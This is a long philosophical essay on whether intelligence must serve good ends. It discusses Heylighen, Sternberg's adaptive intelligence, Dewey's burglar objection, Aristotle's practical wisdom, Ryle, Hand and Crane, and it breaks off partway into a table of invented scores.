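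Animals evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad move before it kills the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Selectors that evolved later work at a greater distance from danger. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, and imagination lets it avoid the bush altogether. Humans can also choose a goal they have only imagined, an ability Heylighen calls *autotely*.

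These selectors also govern what an animal notices. Its values mark a few things as relevant, which narrows what it has to consider. Heylighen thinks that no creature first forms a neutral picture of the world and then decides what it wants, because there is too much to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, far too many to examine.

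The argument gives good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs some values, but it doesn't show which ones. A chess program can't examine every sequence either, and the values it assigns to positions serve only to help it win. Evolved values aren't necessarily decent. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he lists poisoning among the ways people have fought for power. The man who poisons his aunt notices which doctors are careless because he wants her money, so values guide his intelligence as much as anybody's.

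Heylighen himself says the biological part of the argument doesn't apply to built systems. A language model doesn't produce its own parts or act to restore its power supply, and its goals come from its users. He says it has "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, and infers that it has no drive to dominate anyone.

He nevertheless thinks that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, because both are in the same texts. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with something like "evil" and almost certainly not with "OK". A model designing a paperclip factory would not suggest people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He therefore denies that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent, applies to such models.

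But which continuation is plausible depends on the preceding text. In a crime novel, the villain's next words may well be a workable plan for murder, and a good text predictor must be able to supply them. Human writing contains many values, including terrible ones, and a model that has learned them all still has to act on some and not others. Heylighen concedes that developers need to train models to refuse harmful requests. So built systems can have values without having evolved, but those values depend on what people trained the systems to do, which is a much weaker guarantee than the argument from biology seemed to provide.

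### Open-ended intelligence

Heylighen treats survival as the first value, from which the others develop. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, deny that any value has to come first. They object to Legg and Hutter's definition because it assumes an agent that already has a boundary, an environment and a goal. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, in "the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". Giving an agent every goal at once would not fix this, since progress towards some goals would undo progress towards others.

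Weinbaum and Veitas borrow the idea of *individuation* from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. It is the process through which something becomes a distinct individual in distinct surroundings. In their example, two people argue about something they have to do together. During the argument, either may change her mind, and neither can predict what they will agree on. Any agreement they reach becomes part of their relationship, and the remaining disagreements may start the next argument. *Open-ended intelligence* is this kind of process, and Weinbaum and Veitas present it as a generalisation of the cognitive development that Piaget studied in children.

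Weinbaum and Veitas think that an agent's values can also emerge from this process, much as prices settle in a large market. Stalls may start by selling the same goods at very different prices, but the differences shrink as buyers and sellers compare them, until there is a going rate that nobody set in advance. Weinbaum and Veitas also think that an agent's identity can drift. Many small changes, each preserving most of what was there before, may turn the agent into something radically different.

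Weinbaum and Veitas suggest measuring the intelligence of a group of interacting parts by combining how closely the parts' states depend on one another with how many different states the whole can take. A crowd of people who ignore each other has plenty of variety but no coordination, while soldiers marching in step are coordinated but have little variety. Intelligence requires some of both. They don't specify how to combine the two quantities, though, so no one can yet use the formula to rank anything.

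The account explains how an agent comes to have one set of goals and not another, which Legg and Hutter leave out. But its definition of intelligence is extremely wide. Weinbaum and Veitas credit galaxies, rivers and even wars with some limited form of intelligence, which makes the complaint about bacteria look minor. They also have no standard for telling good outcomes from bad ones. They observe that a cancerous cell can be as stable as a healthy one. Under their theory, a tumour is a new individual formed from interacting parts, and the theory gives no reason for a doctor to favour the patient over the tumour.

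### Care as the driver of intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) explains cancer as a shrinking of a cell's concerns. Its co-authors include the biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies. Neighbouring cells can pass signals directly into one another, and a cell that receives an injury signal this way can't tell whether it or its neighbour was injured. The cells therefore act as one larger self. When they lose these connections, they may become cancerous, behaving like single-celled creatures again and treating the rest of the body as their environment.

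The group generalises the idea by defining *stress*, for any agent, as the gap between how things are and how they would best be. *Care* is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the degree to which an agent can identify and seek that relief. The group compares agents by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals each can pursue, which it calls the agent's *cognitive light cone*. A bacterium manages the sugar level around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. People can work for things that will happen after their deaths.

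The widest concern they can find is the vow of the Bodhisattva, a figure in Mahāyāna Buddhism who promises to seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Someone who takes this vow accepts an endless series of problems, each of which requires more understanding. The group therefore proposes the vow as a design principle for artificial intelligence as well as for people.

Someone can care about every living thing and be no good at helping any of them. Doctor and colleagues account for this with a separate cone for what an agent can physically bring about, which doesn't expand when someone vows to care for all living things. The remaining claim is that wider concerns will motivate people to learn more. This is plausible and testable, but a person may also learn a great deal because she wants to beat a rival.

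Doctor and colleagues then consider whether an evil agent could have equally wide concerns. Their first candidate vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. They reply that one person's desires are limited and rather predictable, so his concerns are narrower than they sound. A harder case is Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who wants nothing for himself and tries to stop every being everywhere from awakening. They suggest that he merely wishes to keep things as they are, which would take much less measuring and changing of the world than helping everyone does.

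That seems doubtful. A prison governor who wants to prevent escapes is also trying to keep things as they are, yet he has to understand every tunnel and forged pass the prisoners might think of. If beings have endlessly different ways to awaken, Māra needs endlessly different ways to stop them. The size of an agent's concerns doesn't show whether it is kind. Doctor and colleagues get a benevolent result because they chose a benevolent vow.

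### The burglar

*A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal* (Ralston, 2011) names Randolph Bourne and Allan Bloom among the critics who have challenged Dewey's followers to say what growth is for. Dewey had answered a similar objection late in his career. The objection was that a burglar can grow into a highly expert one through practice, so it seems we must also specify the direction of growth.

In *Experience & Education* (1938), Dewey grants that a man can become more efficient as a burglar, a gangster or a corrupt politician, but asks whether growth in that direction "promotes or retards growth in general". He leaves that question to his readers and gives them a criterion: development along one line is educative only if it leads to continuing growth. A habit that closes off other lines of growth is not educative by this criterion.

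Elsewhere in the book he describes how experience can stunt people's growth. A spoilt child learns to expect others to cater to his whims, so he avoids anything that takes effort and becomes bad at it. Some experiences make people callous and less responsive. Others improve an automatic skill but leave the person in a rut. Burglary might plausibly do all of this. A burglar can't discuss his work with most people, may spend years in prison, and has good reason to avoid thinking too much about the people he steals from.

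The reply works for a burglar like that. But suppose a more gifted burglar studies locks, which leads him to metallurgy and then architecture. He learns about painting to know what is worth stealing, and Italian to sell it abroad. The police never catch him, and at fifty he retires and takes up the cello. He would also do well by skill-acquisition efficiency. A woman who gives up medical school to nurse her father for fifteen years closes off far more lines of development than he does, yet hardly anyone would say she took the worse path.

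Dewey counts moral development as part of growth, so he could answer that the burglar has failed to grow morally. But the burglar has changed in his dealings with other people, by becoming calmer about robbing them. Dewey can call this change a loss and greater sympathy a gain only if he already knows which is better. Counting the avenues for growth that each one leaves open won't settle this, because sympathy closes some too, such as further skill in burglary.

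A better answer is to consider the victims' growth too. A family that lies awake listening for footsteps has less freedom to grow, and Dewey insists that all human experience is ultimately social. If their growth matters as much as the burglar's, he easily fails the test. But this changes the test. Dewey asked whether the burglar's way of life shuts *him* off from further growth, and the idea of growth doesn't require him to give equal weight to other people's. Robert Sternberg, who also starts from adaptation, similarly brings in other people's interests when he ties intelligence to the common good.

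Dewey does give a reason for taking that step, a few pages before he introduces the burglar. He says we should prefer democratic and humane arrangements to harsh ones because they make a better quality of experience available to more people. His biographer Alan Ryan, whom Ralston quotes, thinks democracy was the criterion of growth Dewey needed. The criterion is attractive, but it is a moral one, and a burglar could understand it without caring about it.

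The philosopher Richard Rorty thought it a mistake to ask for a criterion at all, because it would cut the future "down to the size of the present". He was right that we can't list every worthwhile end, since a list drawn up in 1800 would have left out much that people now value. But an incomplete standard can still rule some things out. We can be fairly sure that the future shouldn't include more burglary without knowing everything that people will come to value. Without some such standard, Dewey can criticise a burglar only for ceasing to grow, so he has no objection to one who keeps learning new things, such as Italian.

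## Intelligence as wisdom in the service of the common good

Aristotle would have called the cello-playing burglar clever. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), he describes *cleverness* as skill at reaching any goal, which he considers praiseworthy when the goal is noble and mere cunning when it is bad. He distinguishes it from *practical wisdom*, which is good deliberation about how to live. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, because someone who keeps choosing the wrong means will not live well, even with decent intentions. It also requires good ends, and Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

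In the last two chapters of Book VI, Aristotle argues that people who deliberate begin with some view of what is best and work out what to do from there. He thinks that character shapes this view and that vice distorts it. A greedy man may calculate correctly, but he starts from the idea that money matters most, and his greed stops him from seeing anything wrong with that. Virtue therefore makes the goal right, and practical wisdom finds what serves it. The man who poisoned his aunt fits a description from earlier in Book VI, of a bad man who calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get, but does himself great harm.

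Virtue needs wisdom too. Some people are brave or generous by temperament, but Aristotle compares natural virtue without understanding to a powerful body that moves without sight and falls all the harder. A generous man with no judgement may give his savings to a swindler. If each needs the other, it is hard to see how anyone could acquire either virtue or wisdom. Aristotle answers that they develop together through upbringing, as a child who is guided to act fairly comes to like doing so and to understand why.

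If virtue supplies the goal and wisdom only finds the means, practical wisdom looks like just cleverness in someone who happens to have been well brought up. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant this. Some think he believed wisdom also works out what a vague goal, such as living well, amounts to in a particular case. On their reading, the poisoner has left out part of the reasoning, while on the simpler reading he has reasoned well from a bad goal.

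Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from the ability to pursue any goal, but his distinction doesn't settle which of the two should be called "intelligence". Those who want good ends in the definition can point out that he lists practical wisdom among the virtues of the intellect, so thinking about action is excellent as thinking only if it aims at something good. Those who want to keep good ends out can reply that he needed a separate word for the ability that serves any goal, and that "intelligence", as Terman or Legg and Hutter use it, is much closer in meaning to that word.

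### How Sternberg came to require wisdom

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Cornell University, has moved from something like the second position to the first. He spent much of his career on *successful intelligence*, which *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) defines as the ability to formulate, strive for and, as far as possible, achieve one's goals in life, given one's society and culture. People choose their own goals under this definition, so the poisoner might meet it.

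As recently as 2018, Sternberg wrote that intelligence could serve good ends, as in Nelson Mandela, or bad ones equally well, as in Hitler. *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* (Sternberg, 2018) defined wisdom, by contrast, as using one's abilities and knowledge for a common good, so by definition it could not serve bad ends. He proposed counting wisdom as part of successful intelligence, along with creativity and common sense, to make up for the failings of conventional intelligence.

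A year later he thought that this was only a partial solution. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) imagines someone who devises a weapon that could destroy civilisation, makes sure that it works, and arranges for flawless delivery. This person is creative, analytical and practical, but unwise. If intelligence were the average of these four qualities, each marked out of ten, someone with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 0 would still get nearly 7. A definition that avoids this result has to make wisdom a necessary condition of high intelligence, not just one ingredient. Sternberg instead proposed *adaptive intelligence*, which is ability used in the service of the common good, over the short and long term.

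### The argument from adaptation

Sternberg's case for the new concept has four steps.

1. Nearly all definitions of intelligence agree that it crucially involves adapting to the environment.
2. Adaptation is a biological idea, and in biology what matters is whether a species or a line of descendants survives.
3. Human beings, including many with high test scores, are acting in ways that threaten their survival.
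4. So whatever the tests measure, it is at most a part of intelligence, and may have little to do with it.

Most of Sternberg's evidence is for the third step. He cites climate change, nuclear weapons, an estimated 4.2 million deaths a year from air pollution, and the overuse of antibiotics until they stop working. Meanwhile, average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century. In an interview for Scientific American's *Is the U.S. Education System Producing a Society of “Smart Fools”?*, he asks why this increase isn't helping. He says that general intelligence and scientific literacy are poor predictors of what people believe about climate change, which is his reply to the possible objection that intelligent people understand the problem and others hold them back.

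The harms are real, but he leaves out the successes of the same century, when people eradicated smallpox and roughly doubled average life expectancy. If a population's collective failures count against its intelligence, these successes should count in its favour. Still, the evidence shows that high scores don't guarantee good collective decisions.

The second step, from the adaptation of individuals to the adaptation of species, is the weakest. Binet and Piaget were writing about individuals. Sternberg defends the step by calling individual adaptation "a biologically vacuous concept", because evolutionary biologists study collective levels such as species. This is an overstatement, since most evolutionary biologists since the 1960s have explained adaptations by the advantage they give to individuals or genes, and have distrusted appeals to the good of the species. A trait can spread because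 it helps its bearers have more offspring than their neighbours, even while it pushes the whole species towards extinction.

One of Sternberg's own examples suggests that his argument does not work for both the species and a person's own genes, although he says it does. The example, from the first chapter of his book *Adaptive Intelligence*, is the "tragedy of the commons", in which farmers share a pasture and between them graze more cattle than the grass can support. Suppose there are ten farmers, an extra cow earns its owner £100, and the damage to the grass costs £150, or £15 for each farmer. Whoever adds a cow gains £85, whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each gains £100 and loses £150, so everybody is £50 worse off.

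Sternberg asks how intelligent the farmers were. But a farmer who understood all this and held back alone would lose £135 to her neighbours' cows, instead of £50, and would save very little grass. The farmers' trouble is that they have no agreement they can enforce, which could be true even if each of them were brilliant. So a ruined pasture doesn't show that the people who ruined it were stupid. Intelligence still matters, since somebody has to think of a workable agreement and persuade the others to accept it.

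Survival is also different from the common good. Humanity might last for a million years under a cruel tyranny, and this would not be a failure in biological terms. Sternberg's later work avoids this result by requiring more than survival. In an article for educators, also called *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he says that adaptively intelligent behaviour leads to the flourishing of humanity. Most people would agree that flourishing is better than tyranny, but their reasons are moral and don't come from evolutionary theory. Dewey had to add a similar moral premise to his idea of growth.

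### Four skills and a balance of interests

Adaptive intelligence has four parts, which Sternberg's article describes as both skills and attitudes.

People use creative skills to produce new and compelling ideas. Sternberg thinks creativity depends largely on a willingness to defy other people, one's own earlier beliefs, and assumptions so common that hardly anyone notices them. His example of such an assumption is shaking hands, which few people questioned before the COVID-19 pandemic. People use analytical skills, which ordinary intelligence tests measure best, to check whether the ideas are sound. They use practical skills to put the ideas to work and persuade others to accept them. Practical skills draw on *tacit knowledge*, which is what people need to know in everyday life but are not taught and often can't put into words.

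Wisdom-based skills direct the other three towards a common good. A wise person balances her own interests with those of other people and of larger entities, such as a community or the natural world. She considers the long term as well as the short, applies what Sternberg calls positive ethical values, and recognises the limits of her knowledge. These requirements help somewhat in judging whether the adviser whose neighbours bring her their hardest decisions is wise or merely reassuring. A merely reassuring adviser would tell a farmer what he wants to hear today, and would probably forget to ask how selling the farm will affect his children in ten years.

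Sternberg illustrates the theory with an employee who devises a profitable industrial process and earns a raise and a promotion. He has acted intelligently for himself in the short term. But if the process pollutes, it harms other people and the environment, so he has not been adaptively intelligent.

Balancing interests can leave some people worse off. *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment* (Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues, 2022) discusses a business that has to dismiss workers to survive a downturn. The business can still offer them severance pay, help them look for jobs, and perhaps contribute to their retraining. This is sensible advice for an easy case, but the theory has less to offer if the polluting process provides the only 500 jobs in a poor town. It lists the interests a wise person considers but doesn't weight them, so two thoughtful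 people could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the factory.

Sternberg grants that people who accepted the best evidence of their time may have been adaptively intelligent even if that evidence later turned out to be wrong. He is much harder on people who ignore evidence they could easily look up. He answers the complaint that we can tell what was wise only afterwards by saying that the outcomes were often predictable, and that the people responsible merely wished they would not happen.

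### The test problems

Writing in the education magazine Kappan, Sternberg gives three problems that he and his collaborators have used.

In one, for younger children, Tommy's friends leave their lunch litter around the schoolyard for fun. Tommy has joined in but feels uncomfortable, and fears they will drop him if he objects. In another, an entrepreneur has tested a weight-loss supplement on 200 people for three months. Those who took it lost an average of 21 pounds, compared with one pound for those who took a placebo. An investment firm is considering putting $5.5 million into the product and wants advice. In the last, the country of Vora is diverting water from a river that flows into Tamlin, which is preparing for war.

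None of the problems has a single correct answer. A good answer to the supplement problem includes questions about side effects, addiction, interactions with other drugs, and whether three months was long enough. In the sample answer to the river problem, the two countries agree in advance to accept the majority decision of five experts, one from each country and three from elsewhere, with no right of appeal.

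Examiners give credit for the thinking, not for reaching a particular conclusion. They rate how creative, analytically strong, practical and wise the answer is. They judge wisdom by the theory's own standard, which is whether the answer promotes a common good, balances the interests involved over the short and long term, and applies positive ethical values.

The supplement problem seems good because it rewards people who notice what the trial left out. A clever candidate could easily be so impressed by the 21 pounds that she forgets to ask. The river problem shows how hard the marking will be. The sample answer is fair to both countries, but Vora lies upstream and already has the water, so it has little reason to accept a binding decision. One examiner might reasonably give the answer high marks for wisdom, and another might reasonably give it low marks for practicality.

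A different worry arises from a problem in which Sternberg and colleagues ask what the world needs to do now about climate change, and why. The sample answer recommends solar panels, electric cars, cooler washing, recycling, insulation, less watering of lawns and some work from home, and says that people can't wait for governments and companies. It doesn't indicate which steps would matter most, although setting priorities is surely a large part of judgement. A candidate who argued that household measures achieve little without a carbon tax would contradict the sample answer, and her mark would depend heavily on whether the examiner could assess her reasoning fairly.

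The poisoner could do well on all of these tests. He would know that Tommy ought to speak up, and he would write a moving paragraph about fairness to the school cleaners if a good job depended on his mark. The problems measure whether people can recognise and defend a decent course of action, which is worth knowing, but Sternberg's definition is about how people *use* their abilities. In the Scientific American interview, he divides ethical reasoning into eight steps, from noticing a problem to acting, and says that most people don't get through them all. A written test can't show whether someone would act.

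### Objections and replies

In his book, Sternberg anticipates the objections that his theory is too broad, too philosophical and prescriptive. His articles contain replies relevant to each objection.

One objection is that Sternberg's definition is too broad because it combines several different things under one word. Sternberg agrees that adaptive intelligence is an amalgam, but says that IQ is too, since it combines scores on many subtests. But psychologists have a statistical reason for combining the subtests, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Sternberg would need to show something similar for his four skills, or explain why it doesn't matter.

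A related objection is that Sternberg is describing competence and should call it that. Sternberg and colleagues reply that the founders of the field defined intelligence as adaptation, and that testers changed the meaning. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks IQ has a historical claim to the word, but it doesn't establish Sternberg's new meaning, because Binet didn't define intelligence as adaptation for the common good.

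Critics who call the theory prescriptive object that it tells people how to behave when it should describe an ability. Sternberg asks in reply why saving the species should be a question of values when the decision to test people on number series is not. Lippmann made much the same point with his committee of sports experts, and it is a strong one, since every test reflects somebody's opinion about what is worth measuring. But once a psychologist has decided to use number series, a kind candidate and a cruel one who give the same answers get the same mark. In Sternberg's test, the examiner's view of what is good affects the marking as well as the choice of what to test.

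The choice of problems isn't neutral either. To find out which ones matter most, Sternberg and colleagues took 40 priorities from United Nations lists and searched for related keywords on eight websites, six of which belonged to American newspapers. Health, children, food, water and population ranked highest. The group admits that the sources may reflect the outlook of richer countries. A simpler problem is that "children", "food" and "water" are common words that would turn up often even in a newspaper that took no interest in world affairs.

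Sternberg's best answer to the objection that his account is too philosophical is that somebody has to do the philosophy first. He thinks that psychologists built their tests before they had a theory, and that after more than a century they still don't know what *g* is. In his words, there may be "some value in knowing what one measures before one starts measuring it". Boring hoped instead to learn what intelligence was by measuring it. Boring's approach has produced many findings, whereas Sternberg concedes that nobody has a validated measure of adaptive intelligence. In 2022 he and his colleagues were still developing one.

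A critic might say that polluters are intelligent but greedy. Sternberg answers that they may have general intelligence but can't have adaptive intelligence, which by definition requires behaviour that leads to survival. This follows from his definition but gives the critic no reason to accept that definition. The two can agree on every fact about the polluters, and some philosophers would suspect that Sternberg is offering what they call a persuasive definition.

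### Gottfredson's criticism

Sternberg faced tougher questions about his evidence long before he proposed adaptive intelligence. In *Practical Intelligence in Everyday Life* (2000), he and seven colleagues argued that practical intelligence is distinct from *g* and predicts success at least as well. They measured it mainly with tests of tacit knowledge. In a typical question, a new subordinate asks a manager how to get ahead in the company. The test-taker rates several pieces of advice from 1 to 9, and the score depends on how closely the ratings match experts' ratings.

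Linda Gottfredson, of the University of Delaware, replied in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). She argued that the case relied on a few poorly documented studies in five occupations, and that Sternberg's group had reported the results selectively and ignored a large body of evidence that *g* matters well beyond school. In her view, studies of what people know about particular jobs could not establish a second general intelligence, whatever they found.

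In his answer, published the same year, Sternberg pointed to his whole research programme, which included statistical analyses of the three abilities, teaching experiments and studies in other cultures. One finding from the cultural studies is that Yup'ik children in Alaska can drive a dog sled between villages across miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks. Sternberg thinks most of their teachers would die on the same journey. He has also reported that adding tests of creative and practical skills to the usual entrance examination doubled its accuracy in predicting first-year results at college. This evidence is a little awkward for him, because he elsewhere calls school grades a weak criterion for judging a test of intelligence.

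These findings show that ordinary tests miss skills that can matter a lot. But Gottfredson's main point was about generality, and she seems to be right about that. A child who can cross the tundra may be helpless on an underground railway, so her skill doesn't obviously show *general* practical intelligence. The criticism applies to adaptive intelligence to the extent that it keeps the practical component of the earlier theory. It doesn't affect the claim that wisdom belongs in the definition, because correlations with job performance can't prove or disprove that claim.

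### The Vatican's note

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, was published by two Vatican departments in January 2025. It follows the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing *intellect*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *reason*, the step-by-step process of reaching it. According to the note, human intelligence uses both, and belongs to a creature with a body who lives among other people and was made by God to seek the truth. The note therefore describes intelligence as involving an openness to life's ultimate questions and an orientation towards the true and the good, rather than reducing it to the performance of tasks.

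Something can be oriented toward an end without achieving it. Eyes are for seeing even if their owner keeps them shut, and a man can use an intellect made for truth and goodness to plan a murder. The note's account therefore allows that the poisoner is intelligent but misusing his intelligence, as someone misuses a medicine by poisoning people with it. Sternberg can't say quite the same about adaptive intelligence, because by his definition a person who uses his abilities against the common good has less of it.

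The note argues that engineers use the word "intelligence" too narrowly when they judge a system by its output, regardless of how the system produced it. It holds that machines can perform tasks but don't think. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks that a mind is whatever does what a mind does, would ask what test could reveal the difference. The note appeals to embodiment, relationships and a spiritual nature to explain the difference. Readers who don't share its theology may accept that the first two matter and still wonder why a machine could never have them.

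The note's warning about functional definitions is easier to accept. If intelligence is performance, and people respect one another for their intelligence, then someone who can't perform may seem worth less. The note says that human dignity doesn't depend on abilities, and applies this to unborn children, unconscious patients and old people who are suffering. A psychologist who defines intelligence by test scores can agree, as long as she doesn't treat the scores as a measure of anyone's worth.

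### Wisdom as a way of handling intractable problems

*Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), by Samuel G. B. Johnson, Igor Grossmann and other psychologists and computer scientists, defines wisdom as the ability to deal with intractable problems, which no one can solve by calculation. The definition doesn't mention the good. A problem may be intractable because the goal is unclear, nobody can list the possible outcomes or their probabilities, nothing like it has happened before, tiny differences may have huge effects, or there are too many options to examine. Deciding whether to sell the family farm is intractable in at least two of these ways, since the farmer may not know what he wants and nobody knows what the land will be worth in twenty years.

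People use two kinds of strategies to cope with such problems. *Task-level* strategies, such as rules of thumb and stories about how one thing leads to another, deal with the problem itself. *Metacognitive* strategies deal with one's own thinking, and include recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other points of view, and noticing when a familiar rule doesn't suit the situation. In one of the paper's examples, an eminent cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues argue that AI researchers have worked mostly on task-level strategies, and that better metacognition would make machines more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

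This is the most usable of the definitions because researchers can check whether a person or a machine is overconfident without first agreeing on the common good. But another of the paper's examples shows that the definition leaves out whether a person's goals are good. A political consultant who wants his candidate to win imagines that she has lost, and works out what might have gone wrong. This planning is wise, and would be just as wise if she were a would-be dictator. The poisoner planned in the same way when he thought through the questions a suspicious doctor might ask.

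Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues hope that wise machines will take account of people's differing values and avoid harmful actions, and they suggest this as an alternative to building in one set of values. Metacognition should prevent some harm, because much harm comes from people who are sure of themselves and wrong. It is less clear why it would stop an agent that understands other people's values but doesn't care about them. Confidence tricksters, for example, are often very good at seeing things from the victim's point of view. To rule them out, the definition would need to include some concern for other people.

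### Part of intelligence, or its guide

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness but counts it as an excellence of the intellect, so he gives no simple answer to whether wisdom is part of intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* describes intelligence as directed towards the good, but still treats wisdom as something further that people need to use technology well and can't get from machines. Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues hold that a system can act intelligently without acting wisely. Yet the strategies they describe would help almost any agent reach almost any goal, so Legg and Hutter could accept them as part of intelligence without changing their formula.

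Sternberg links intelligence to wisdom, though not always in the same way. In the 2021 article, wisdom-based skills are one of the four parts of adaptive intelligence. A year later, Sternberg and colleagues call adaptive intelligence "a subset of wisdom", because wisdom deals with every kind of conflict between people and adaptive intelligence only with problems that matter for the future of the world. The example of Tommy and his litter does not seem to fit this later definition of adaptive intelligence.

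Whether wisdom is part of intelligence or a separate thing that guides it makes little practical difference to schools. Either way, they should teach people like the man who invented the polluting process to consider others. If wisdom is part of intelligence, schools must teach this in order to develop intelligence. The inventor is as intelligent as his test scores suggest only if wisdom is separate. Sternberg was already recommending such teaching in 2017, when he told Scientific American that intelligence without creativity, common sense and wisdom was not such a good thing to have. His later theory implies much the same advice for schools, but under it the inventor no longer counts as highly intelligent.

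## Whether the everyday word names one thing

Some philosophers think people use the word "intelligent" to judge how well someone does something, not to name a quality with a hidden nature. If they are right, we can't find out whether the inventor of the polluting process is really highly intelligent by investigating intelligence itself, as chemists found out what water is by investigating water.

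### Ryle on doing things well

Gilbert Ryle gave the classic version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the belief that an intelligent action has two parts, theorising in the head and then a bodily movement that carries out the plan. He argued that this belief leads to an infinite regress, because people can also theorise intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed intelligent theorising beforehand, that theorising would need more theorising before it, and nobody could begin.

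For Ryle, acting intelligently means doing an activity well by the standards of that activity. A circus clown uses his mind as he tumbles, even though he doesn't normally plan each fall beforehand. We judge a boxer's cleverness by how he fights, so one who plans superbly but boxes badly is an inferior fighter, though he may be a brilliant theorist of boxing. On this view, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are activities, and in a 1974 paper Ryle called "How intelligent is he?" an "over-generic question".

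Ryle did not count every good result as a sign of intelligence. A soldier may hit the bull's eye by luck or by skill, but a skilled soldier will come close again even if the wind strengthens or the target moves. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese quotes Ryle's summary in *Intelligence Socialism*: "What distinguishes sensible from silly operations is not their parentage but their procedure". By "parentage", Ryle meant an earlier act of thinking.

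### Three objections from Hand

Hand first objects that we can always ask what a competent person is competent at, but it is odd to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at. Christopher Winch, a philosopher of education who follows Ryle, had pointed to phrases such as "an intelligent footballer". Hand replies that the phrase may just describe a footballer who is also intelligent, as "a bald footballer" describes one who is also bald. Or it may mean that he plays intelligently, as someone else might play generously, in which case a general quality of mind affects how he plays.

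On either reading, people who call someone an intelligent footballer should be willing to call him intelligent. Pavese observes that they are much less willing to do this than to infer that a mathematical genius is a genius. This is her observation about English, not an experimental result, but it seems right. English speakers also call people clever with their hands or with money. So such words have a restricted use that fits Ryle's view, as well as the unrestricted use that Hand describes.

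Hand's second objection is that competence is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. Slow learners may become competent in the end, while the girl in his calculus example is intelligent before she is competent. This is convincing about people but less so about actions. If a surgeon who took twice as long as her classmates to qualify now deals brilliantly with unexpected bleeding, it would be strange to deny that she acted intelligently because of how long she had trained. The calculus example is harder for Ryle. He could say that the girl is already good at working out an unfamiliar subject, but then we are partly judging how well she learns, which is close to Hand's view that intelligence is an aptitude for theorising.

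The third objection is that if intelligence is competence, stupidity should be the lack of it, and anyone who has never learned chess would be a stupid chess player. John White, another philosopher influenced by Ryle, avoids this by defining stupidity as a failure to use an ability one already has, perhaps because of tiredness or panic. Hand objects that this makes stupidity a passing event, so that no person could be called stupid. White accepts that consequence and calls talk of stupid people "logically awry", but he didn't need to. A stupid person could be someone who often fails to use what he knows, just as a clumsy person is someone who often drops things. White's definition still doesn't cover a man who has heard the rules of chess twenty times and can't grasp them, since he has no ability that he is failing to use. Hand's account explains this case better because the man's trouble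 is with learning.

Both accounts therefore describe part of ordinary usage. We sometimes call an action intelligent because someone did it well, and a person intelligent because she learns easily.

### Crane's case against a scale

Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at the Central European University in Vienna, defends a newer version of the view in Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). Crane calls intelligence an *evaluative concept*, meaning that it appraises what it is applied to, as "rational" and "skilful" do. Someone who thinks badly is still thinking, so "intelligent" describes how good the thinking is and doesn't name a further process.

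Crane thinks the word "intelligence" applies only to cognitive tasks, which is why nobody speaks of the intelligence of the pain system. But he counts dealing with other people as a cognitive task. A man who is hopeless at logic may see at once why his sister is upset, and we call him emotionally intelligent. Crane thinks this judgement depends heavily on context, and that emotional intelligence has no deep psychological nature. He calls the IQ testers' use of the word a "narrow stipulation" covering a small range of tasks.

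He concludes from this that we can study what human cognitive capacities are, but that there is no further question about the nature of intelligence. So he thinks there is no single scale on which to rank people, animals and machines, and no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence or the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow.

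The fact that "intelligent" is an evaluative word doesn't show that intelligence has no hidden nature. "Fertile" is evaluative too, since fertile soil is soil that is good for growing things, yet chemists have discovered a lot about what makes soil fertile, and farmers can measure the nitrogen in a field. An evaluative word can name something with a hidden nature if the things we praise with it have a common cause, and only research, not an analysis of the word, can show whether they do. The positive correlations among people's scores on mental tests are some evidence of a common cause, though not proof. But the comparison with soil also supports Crane. Blueberries thrive in acid soil where cabbages do badly, so we may be unable to say which of two fields is more fertile until we know the crop.

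A concept can be evaluative and still be measurable. Driving examiners judge how well people drive using a published list of faults, and chess federations rank players by a single number based on their results. People make a value judgement when they choose the standard, but whether someone meets it is then a matter of fact.

Intelligence is harder to put on one scale because there are so many tasks and no agreed way to weight them, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula. The psychologist Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English schoolchildren to copy shapes in different materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper, the Zambian children did better with bent wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay. We can compare the groups on each material, but we can't tell from these results which group is better at copying shapes in general.

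### Superintelligence without a single scale

Some overall rankings don't depend on how we weight the tasks. Suppose that three people get these invented marks out of ten:

| | Proving theorems | Diagnosing illness | Settling quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 9 | 8 |

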